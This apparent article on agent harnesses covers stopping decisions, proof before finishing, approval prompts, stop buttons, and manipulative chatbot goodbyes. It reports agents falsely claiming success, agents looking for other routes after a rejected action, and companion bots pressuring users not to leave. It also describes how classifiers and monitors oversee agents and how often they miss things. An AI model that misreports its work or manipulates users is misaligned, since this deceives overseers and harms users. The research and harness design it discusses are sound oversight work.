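Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues tried a reminder from the harness. A monitor checks the tool results for telling combinations, such as a refused edit, a file that belongs to the administrator and a refused attempt to change its permissions. It then adds a message listing these observations, prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible, and provides a partly completed request for help. The agent can still continue.

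On 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers each, agents asked for help in 42.5% of runs with the monitor, up from 16.3%. When an agent asked, a script removed the barrier and let it resume. The share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, with no clear change on tasks without a barrier. Most of the gain came from file permissions. When the agent couldn't write to source files, requests rose from 4 to 79 out of 102. When the sandbox had stopped working, requests fell slightly, from 62 to 59, because the monitor issued no reminders about that fault. Repeated connection errors can occur whether a failure is permanent or temporary.

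### Recognising a failure without acting on it

ImpasseBench shows that the evidence was in the transcript, but not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, measured a model's conclusions and its actions separately.

Their agents answer factual questions with a search tool and can take up to eight actions. In some runs the search fails every time, returning a paragraph about another question. In others it recovers after one, two or three failures, so quitting at the first failure would be a mistake. After each result, the researchers copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy whether the result was useful, and discard the copy so that the question doesn't affect the original conversation.

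The models called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time but rarely stopped using it. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292. They could have done better by answering from memory. Left alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284 questions at that point, but when the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

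To find out what does make agents stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of different runs:

Δ = P(answers, given that every result so far was useless) − P(answers, given that the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

The agent itself judges which results are useful or useless. An agent that always stops at a fixed step scores zero, because its history doesn't affect when it stops. One that stops when useless results accumulate scores above zero. All four open models scored below zero, between −0.02 and −0.11, so a longer run of useless results didn't make them more likely to stop. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent with a useful earlier result has more to base an answer on. But even in a separate statistical model that allowed for this, the smaller models showed no tendency to stop as useless results accumulated.

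The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so the agents may have seen no reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the agents both things, allowed answers from memory and added a counter. The three smaller models then did answer, but 51–79% of their answers on a failing source came on the final action. When the researchers doubled the limit, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls on a failing source and got no more answers right.

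Other hints worked little better. Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too soon. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B but not for the other two open models. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on that count.

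The method that worked was enforced stopping. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the harness removed every action except giving an answer. Average success across the six kinds of run rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stopping point did not change when the budget doubled. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without enforcement. Its success rate with a failing source still rose from 40% to 51% under enforcement, although its average gain over 100 questions wasn't statistically significant.

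The agents judged each result well but failed to turn a series of judgements into a decision. A developer can therefore use their judgements and have the harness make the decision with a counter and one `if` statement. Asking for the judgements takes three to five extra model calls per question, but for models that write their judgements in their reasoning, a keyword search of that text worked nearly as well.

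The rule isn't always the best choice. Stating the budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success from 19.2% to 32.8%, while enforcement raised it only to 23.7%, because this model's main fault was answering too early. Combining the two gave 37.5%. The limit of five also suits an experiment in which sources either recover within three failures or never recover. With a real search service that recovered on the sixth attempt, the agent would stop one attempt too soon.

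### Stopping with work left to do

Agents in these experiments needed a push to stop, but on long research and engineering tasks, many stop on their own with most of the available time unused.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, examined 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 tasks such as making a program faster or training a better model. Each task has a budget of 2 to 12 hours, and the researchers scored nearly every version the agent saved. Agents ended 65.6% of the runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself and typically used 21% of the budget. GLM-5.2 ended 38% of its runs itself and typically used the full budget.

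These tasks seldom have a clear finish, because a fast program can usually be made a little faster. To see whether runs that ended early could have gained more, Zheng and colleagues compared each one with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 points on FrontierSWE, a second benchmark.

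The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, not because their scores had levelled off. On AutoLab, only 26% of these last submissions set a new best score, compared with 47% of the same runs' other submissions. Once the researchers accounted for the time of the last submission, the current score didn't predict stopping. In 86.7% of the cases where the agent chose to stop, it claimed in its last message that the work was complete. Only 3.4% of these messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in 10.1% of runs.

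An agent that stops early can still be a good choice. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last in points gained per hour of budget, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in points gained per hour of actual work, and GPT-5.5 came second. Someone who pays by the hour might prefer them, though someone who has set aside the whole night for one job would not.

When an agent quits with time left, the harness can use that time to start afresh. Zheng and colleagues calculated from recorded runs that doing this after every quit, and keeping the best result, would add 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting stalled runs as well, after a long stretch without improvement, would score 4.6 and 11.5 points lower than restarting only on quits. A stalled run is less likely to improve soon, but the size of its next improvement depends on how far behind it is. On AutoLab, the next improvement was 6.5 points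 larger for a run 10 points behind other runs of the same task. Stopping every stalled run therefore ends some of those with the most to gain. Zheng and colleagues did not make any stopped agent continue to see what it would do.

With a definite finish line, it is easier to tell whether an agent stopped too soon. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, gave five models 51 tasks in which the agent receives a published paper, its code and a bare computer, and must install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. When the run ends, for whatever reason, a hidden test tries a short version of that experiment. The table gives the number of runs that passed, by what ended them:

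| Model | Agent stopped | Time ran out | Steps ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 of 31 | 7 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 of 25 | 2 of 17 | 2 of 9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 13 of 28 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 14 |
| Grok-4.20 | 4 of 32 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3 of 45 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 59 of 161 | 13 of 65 | 2 of 29 |

An agent's decision to stop is some evidence of success. Of the runs that agents ended themselves, 37% passed, compared with 16% of those that a limit cut off. But how reliable the decision is depends heavily on the model. When it stopped, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right four times out of five, and GPT-5.4-Mini was right once in fifteen. In 15 runs, the agent made the opposite mistake and was still working when it reached the limit, although the computer could already run the experiment.

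In 60 of the 102 failures where the agent chose to stop, it wrote that it had succeeded. Most of these agents had tested the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up a method for fine-tuning language models. It installed the method's own library, tried it on a toy model, saw the test pass and declared success. The paper's experiment used a real language model and needed another package, which the agent had never installed. In another 32 failures, the agent reported only partial success, so it stopped even though it could tell the work was incomplete.

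Other benchmarks show the same overconfidence. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes "false finishes", in which an agent completes most of a long task and stops with plenty of time left. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and a database records what really happened. Among agents that gave an explicit completion signal, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Asking another model to read the transcript is a weak safeguard, because model judges take confident wording and long series of actions as signs of success, and false claims come with both.

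### Why agents make both mistakes

The explanation may partly be that models differ in how readily they stop, whatever the task. The GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit on ImpasseBench's persistent barriers, and the slightly older GPT-5.5 was the quickest to stop on AutoLab. A general readiness to stop would look like good judgement on ImpasseBench and poor judgement on AutoLab.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes continues too long and sometimes stops too early. It used up its steps in 40.5% of the blocked runs on ImpasseBench, yet it ended 87% of its AutoLab runs itself, typically with about four fifths of the time left. On DeployBench, it reached the step limit in 14 runs and stopped on its own without succeeding in 15.

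The tasks differ in whether the agent has something to hand in. On AutoLab, it can submit a working program within the first hour and describe it as complete. On a read-only disk, it has nothing to submit, and every tool call returns another error that looks as though it might be fixable. An agent that stops only when it has something to submit would stop early on AutoLab and use up its budget on ImpasseBench. Zheng and colleagues' finding that stops follow submissions supports this explanation, but no experiment has yet tested it by varying only whether the agent has something to submit. The benchmarks also used different harnesses and budgets, which could account for part of the contrast.

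In both settings, agents' decisions to stop depend too little on the evidence. An agent continues for dozens of steps after learning that it can't write to the disk, but stops working on a program that it could still improve. So a general instruction to be more or less persistent would tend to replace one mistake with the other. Permission to answer from memory had that effect on Qwen3-8B, and the option of asking for help had a smaller effect of the same kind on GPT-5.6 Terra. The harness needs to tie the decision to particular evidence, as the rule of five useless results does for a failing source.

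### Requiring evidence before the agent may finish

To prevent premature stops, the harness can reject an agent's claim that a task is complete until the agent supports it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes and tests one such system, Evidence-Carrying Termination, which has four parts.

1. **Contract.** Before the run, someone other than the agent lists the answers that the task requires. For each answer, the contract specifies which things and dates it must cover, how many pieces of evidence it needs and which calculations the agent may use.
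2. **Record of tool results.** As the agent works, trusted code files a receipt for every tool call. The receipt shows whether the call succeeded, what value it returned and what that value refers to. It also holds digital fingerprints of the request and the response, which reveal any later change.
3. **Certificate.** To finish, the agent submits a structured list of claims. Each claim names the required answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that connects them. The certificate also carries fingerprints of the task and of the whole record, so the agent can't use one from a different run.
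4. **Deterministic check.** An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compares the certificate with the contract and the record. It returns "complete" only if every claim passes every test. Otherwise it returns "continue" with the reason.

Suppose the lamp shop asks an agent for the total refunds that its Leeds branch paid in March. The agent makes two queries and then tries to finish:

```
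contract   march_refunds: sum of refunds, Leeds, 1-31 March
record     r1: Leeds, 1-15 March, 120 pounds
           r2: Leeds, 1-15 April,  80 pounds
claim      march_refunds = 200 pounds, the sum of r1 and r2
```

The program first confirms that the fingerprints match and that the certificate contains only the one required answer. Both receipts exist, and both queries succeeded. The program then compares the dates and finds that receipt r2 covers April, so it rejects the claim and gives the wrong period as the reason. The arithmetic is correct and £200 is a plausible total, so a reader who looked only at the answer would probably accept it. The agent now has a specific fault to repair, so it queries 16–31 March and gets £95. It then submits a new certificate for £215, based on r1 and the new receipt, which passes the check.

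Each test catches different errors. When Liu removed the comparison of dates and subjects in an experiment on prepared records, the system missed 12 of 36 date or subject errors. When he removed the recalculation, it accepted all 36 answers in which he had altered the value after the agent retrieved it.

Liu then ran live agents on new tasks, starting some runs with complete evidence and others with something missing. None of the 66 runs with missing evidence ended in an unsupported answer under the certificate system, compared with 40 under an existing controller that had a looser check. A language model that read the whole record accepted unsupported answers in 18 of them, but it also sent back 21 of the 66 runs with complete evidence, while the certificate system sent back none.

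The stricter check didn't reduce the number of properly supported answers. The system reached one in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller. The other 35 runs never reached a supported answer within their budget, so the check still needs a hard limit as a backup. For a refund report, the system added little to each run, averaging 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens, 2.34 more seconds and about a quarter of a US cent more than the controller.

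The evidence for the system is narrow. Liu tested it with one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on artificial tasks in six forms, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. He also designed most of the faults to match what the program checks. On three other kinds of fault, new to the live experiment, the system made unsupported stops in none of 18 runs and the controller in 6 of 18, but these samples are small.

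A valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from the record. If the shop's database has the wrong refund amount, the certificate will support the wrong total. If the contract leaves out a requirement, the program won't check for it. In the DeployBench example, a contract that required only a working library would have accepted the toy test. Someone has to know in advance that the paper's own experiment must run, and state that requirement in a form a program can check. That is feasible for a monthly total, but much harder for a request like "improve this codebase".

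The check also doesn't handle blocked tasks. If the refund database goes down before the second query, the agent can't produce a valid certificate, and the program will keep returning "continue". Liu leaves the decision that an agent is stuck to a separate rule, because a failed check doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. ImpasseBench's tool for asking a person covers this case if someone is available to read the request and can act on it. Agents described the obstacle well in their requests, but 35.7% of the requests on persistent barriers didn't fully describe what the agent had already done and tested.

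## Letting the user interrupt, approve and take over

A person can step into a running loop when the agent asks for help, as some agents did in ImpasseBench. The harness can also pause for the person before every action, before risky actions only, or when the agent reaches a limit. A stop button lets the person interrupt at any moment.

AutoGen gave each agent one of three human-input modes, a scheme AG2 still uses. In ALWAYS mode, the harness prompts the person for input every time the agent is due to reply, and the person can write something, press Enter to let the agent answer, or type "exit". In TERMINATE mode, the default, the harness prompts the person only when the chat is about to end. In NEVER mode, it doesn't prompt them at all.

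These modes treat every reply the same way, which is awkward once agents have tools. In ALWAYS, the lamp shop's employee gets the same prompt whether the agent is about to look up an order or refund it. In TERMINATE, the refund could go through long before anyone sees a prompt. Newer toolkits therefore tie the pause to particular actions.

| When the person comes in | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
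| Before every action | AG2's ALWAYS mode | People stop reading the prompts |
| Before risky actions | A refund above £50 | The rule can miss a risky action |
| At a limit | AG2's TERMINATE mode | The damage may come before the limit |
| When the agent asks | A question about which lamp to refund | The agent may not ask |
| At any moment | A stop button | Someone has to be watching |

Agents differ in when they ask the user for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code change. OpenAI's Codex runs operations inside a sandbox without asking and requests approval only for those that cross the sandbox's boundary.

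### Pausing before an action

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the harness records the request instead of running the tool, then returns a saved state and a list of pending requests. The application shows the requests to a person, records the decisions and resumes the same run from that state. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says the application can store the state if the review will take a while.

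The developer can also supply a rule that decides call by call:

```
async def needs_review(ctx, params, call_id):
    return params["amount"] > 50       # pounds
```

With this rule on the shop's refund tool, a £12 refund goes straight through and an £80 refund waits for an employee. Such a rule works only if it checks the right information. A sample in *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide for the SDK's Python edition, pauses an email if its subject line contains "refund", so an email headed "Your money is on its way" would go out without review.

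A person can also approve a tool for the rest of the run. This option saves time, but it approves later calls to the tool whatever the amount, so an employee who chooses it for an £80 refund has also approved an £800 one later in the run.

Rejecting a request doesn't stop the agent. The harness sends the model a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and the run continues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after a refusal. If the employee wants the agent to drop the refund, the rejection message should include that instruction, or the employee should stop the run.

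LangGraph's `interrupt()` function can pause a program at any point in its code, save the state and wait indefinitely. Resuming requires the same thread identifier, since a new one starts an empty conversation. LangChain advises developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. In the refund case, another employee may have paid the customer in the meantime.

Claude Code has several permission modes, and the user can switch between them during a session. In manual mode, Claude asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A second mode lets it edit files in the project folder and run common file commands, including the delete command, without asking. In plan mode, Claude normally can't edit the source code until the user approves its plan. Bypass mode skips nearly all checks.

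In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in this mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the model and turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

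### What a stop button has to do

A stop button is a user exit, a way to end the loop regardless of what the model outputs. The harness has to carry out the stop itself, because a model may not follow a request to stop.

When a user interrupts an agent, the harness first needs a rule for when to stop it. Eino, a toolkit from the open-source project CloudWeGo, lets the developer choose between stopping immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. Waiting for the tools lets them finish their work, but a tool that hangs would keep the agent from ever stopping. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* therefore recommends a timeout, after which the harness stops the agent immediately. The Python edition of OpenAI's toolkit stops immediately by default but can instead finish the current step, which *Streaming*, another page of its guide, calls a "turn".

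Stopping the model may not stop its tools. Ably, which makes messaging infrastructure for applications, warns that a tool keeps running until it finishes unless its code checks for the stop signal. A stop request can also fail silently if the user's program lacks permission to send it. The screen should therefore show "stopping" until the harness confirms that everything has stopped.

It is sometimes better to let an operation finish after the user interrupts. When a user presses Ctrl+C in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, a file write already in progress completes, so the file isn't left half written. Less helpfully, Ctrl+C first removes any queued prompts, one per press. According to GitHub, it cancels the current operation only when the queue is empty, so a user with three prompts queued has to press it four times.

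The stop also has to reach subagents and background jobs. By default, cancelling an agent in Eino affects only the main agent, and developers must choose an option to pass the cancellation on to agents running as its tools. Claude Code has a separate command for killing background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. In OpenAI's hosted agent service, subagents share the main agent's files and inherit its credentials for some tools, so a subagent that kept running after the stop could continue to change files the user thought were finished. Agents run by another organisation are even harder to reach.

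After the halt, the harness has to save its state. OpenAI's *Streaming* tells developers to wait for a signal that the run has settled, because the toolkit may still be saving the conversation after the text stops appearing. The application can then continue the unfinished turn as it would after an approval. In OpenAI's hosted service, cancelling the turn keeps the conversation but deleting the session removes it, so an application that offers both needs a clearly labelled button for each.

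Users often press stop because they want the agent to do something else. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, describes a user who asked an agent to update a README file. The agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Claude Code keeps the work done so far when the user presses Esc, which suits this kind of correction.

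Undoing the agent's work is a separate operation, and it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Copilot can restore the files it changed to their state before a chosen prompt, but it skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps no record of a turn that changed more than 500 files. According to GitHub's instructions, the tool leaves the user's own later edits alone, but according to a warning on the same page, it reverts them, so it would be wise to copy them first.

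### Resuming after one of three emails

Suppose the lamp shop asks an agent to email Ana, Ben and Chloe about a product recall. The model passes all three messages to one tool:

```
def send_all(emails):
    for email in emails:
        if stop_pressed():
            pause()
        send(email)
```

The tool sends Ana's email. The user then presses stop to check Ben's address. The stop works because the tool pauses before sending the two remaining emails, including Ben's.

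In LangGraph, a pause abandons the function that was running, and when the user presses resume, the function starts again from its first line. The loop therefore begins with Ana again and sends her a second email, because there is no record of what the tool has already done.

A harness that resumes by calling the model again can make the same mistake. If the stop cut the tool off before it returned a result, the transcript contains a request to send three emails but no record that one was already sent. The model may well generate a request to send all three again.

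The remedy is to record each email separately, outside the function:

```
def send_all(job_id, emails):
    for email in emails:
        key = (job_id, email.recipient)
        if log.get(key) == "sent":
            continue
        if stop_pressed():
            pause()
        log.set(key, "sending")
        send(email, key)
        log.set(key, "sent")
```

When the function resumes, it finds Ana's key in the log and moves on to Ben. The job identifier has to stay the same across the pause, or the log will appear empty. The key uses the recipient instead of the text because the model might reword the message on a second attempt.

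If a hard stop kills the program after the mail service accepts Ana's email but before the last line runs, the email is still marked "sending" in the log. Sending it again could give her a duplicate, but if the program skips her, she may get no warning. The code above sends it again, which is safe only if the mail service ignores a second message with the same key. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. LangChain recommends making any operation before a pause idempotent. If the mail service doesn't ignore repeats, the harness should look for the email in the service's records or ask the user.

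Developers can also put the sending and the pause in separate functions, since LangGraph saves its state between them. One developer complained on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, that this "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Separating them is still worth doing, but if a function fails after sending and before finishing, it can send again when the harness retries it.

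The log also lets the harness tell the user accurately that the message was sent to Ana but not to Ben or Chloe. The harness should write this report rather than the model, because the model may never have received the result of its tool call.

### How people use these controls

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to analyse millions of interactions, including Claude Code sessions. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

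Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that new users check actions beforehand, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading about the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without interruption.

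The trend may not show individuals changing their habits. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Claude classified the reasons, so these figures are approximate.

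The researchers also examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, where they couldn't follow whole sessions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

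According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

### Approving every action or stepping in when needed

Approval has one clear advantage over a stop button because it comes before the action. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute may find the agent has finished. Reviewing the result afterwards doesn't solve this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, notes that an action's effects may never appear in the code the agent hands over.

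People who have to answer hundreds of permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably safe. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

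The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier missed. Together they would have blocked 943, so adding a person to review every command would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point.

This is strong evidence of inattention, but the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Someone looking after a company's live database might read more carefully. The results also favour Anthropic's own product. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

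One reply to the fatigue argument is that people would pay attention to prompts if they were fewer and better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

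The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this reply, since a plan gives the user something meaningful to judge. But it is weak evidence about safety, because a user may reject a plan just to improve the design. Approving a plan also leaves the details to the agent, and a prompt about one action can't show a danger that arises from a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens for this problem with 80 volunteers. One screen linked each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences.

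Anthropic favours monitoring. Its February study argued that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to intervene effectively. Its data show that users intervene, but not whether they do so in time. Preventing damage is not among the five common reasons it lists for interruptions, although some of the work interrupted as "excessive" may have been harmful. The experiment with dangerous commands had no group that watched the agent with a stop button. People who miss a dangerous command when a prompt shows it to them may also miss it in a scrolling list of actions.

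Using a classifier to review actions avoids fatigue but introduces other errors. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

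The most promising approach is for software to handle routine actions and ask a person about the few that can't be undone. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the person would get one prompt for every 125 tool calls and could reasonably be expected to read it. The harness would have to identify those actions correctly, and a developer can do some of this in advance by marking the refund and email tools. Users could also write standing rules themselves, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

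Rules and classifiers don't replace the agent's own questions, because an agent that doesn't know which lamp to refund can make an authorised refund for the wrong one. Anthropic's February study called such questions an important kind of oversight, but auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask them. A user who wants the questions can request them in the prompt or choose another mode.

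## Ending a conversation between a person and a chatbot

A user can leave a chatbot by closing the window, whereas stopping an agent halfway through a refund takes careful engineering. Many people say goodbye first, and the model answers as it would any other message. Its reply can close the conversation or give the user a reason to stay.

### The reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied goodbyes in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. They first measured how often people say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Conversations with more messages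 were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the very long ones did.

The researchers then tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. After four messages from each side, the researchers sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the companion's reply. Two people classified the replies by hand. No real user was trying to leave, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells".

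PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish 0%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something worth staying for (16%) or described holding the user back (13%). A few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Some replies used more than one of these tactics.

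De Freitas and colleagues point out that these companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits this explanation. But the test can't show what the companies intended. The researchers chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-created ones. A model playing a possessive boyfriend may refuse to let the user go because the role suggests it, even if nobody designed it to retain customers. The company can still prevent such replies.

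To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then chose and sent a farewell, as instructed on screen. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same manipulative replies or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

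| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Objects that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

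The hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked best. By these averages, people sent about 16 times as many messages as after the neutral goodbye (the abstract says up to 14 times) and stayed six times as long. That was only about 80 seconds more, and many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75.4% of participants repeated that they were going. Many did so politely, including one who answered a plea from the companion not to be left alone with "You have been more than enough."

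The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies led people to write more partly by making them angry. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a third experiment, the hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The experiments didn't include people who had talked to the same companion for months, who may find it harder to leave or may have learned to ignore these replies. The participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, not because they had their own reason to leave, such as needing to go to bed.

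The last column of the table shows the more worrying result. A companion that describes grabbing the user's arm annoys people enough that its maker loses customers. The hint kept people chatting longest and didn't make them more inclined to quit, complain publicly or hold the company liable. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would see no reason to remove the hint.

A better reply would be like the neutral goodbye, which wished people a calm and peaceful day without asking a question or withholding anything. If the user needs to know something before leaving, such as that a draft is unsaved, the chatbot should state it in that message instead of hinting at it.

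General-purpose chatbots raise the same issue in a milder form. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A reply designed to keep a user who has said they are leaving would be hard to reconcile with either of those two values.

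OpenAI also tests for "emotional reliance", which Search Engine Journal describes as an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The company reported that a version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Those figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians, and they don't separately measure how the model responds when a user says goodbye.

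### Limits on how long a chat can last

Some people don't want to stop chatting, and a polite goodbye won't change that. Companies and lawmakers have two main reasons for limiting long chats anyway. First, the model's behaviour can drift as the developer's instructions become a smaller part of the transcript. Second, users can become attached. Assemblymember Bores, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argued that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts this process.

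Microsoft set a strict limit on chat length in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot produced hostile messages and declarations of love in long conversations. The company said that very long sessions could confuse the model. It allowed users five questions per chat and 50 per day. After five questions, a user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Microsoft began raising both limits within days.

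A gentler approach is to remind people of the time and let them decide whether to stop. ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. New York and California require companion chatbots to show some notices, and in 2026 both states passed stricter laws to protect minors.

| Law | Start date | Whom it protects | Duties that bear on ending a chat |
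|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | November 2025 | All users | A notice at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | Minors | No emotional appeals |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 for the duties listed | Children under 18 | Limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |

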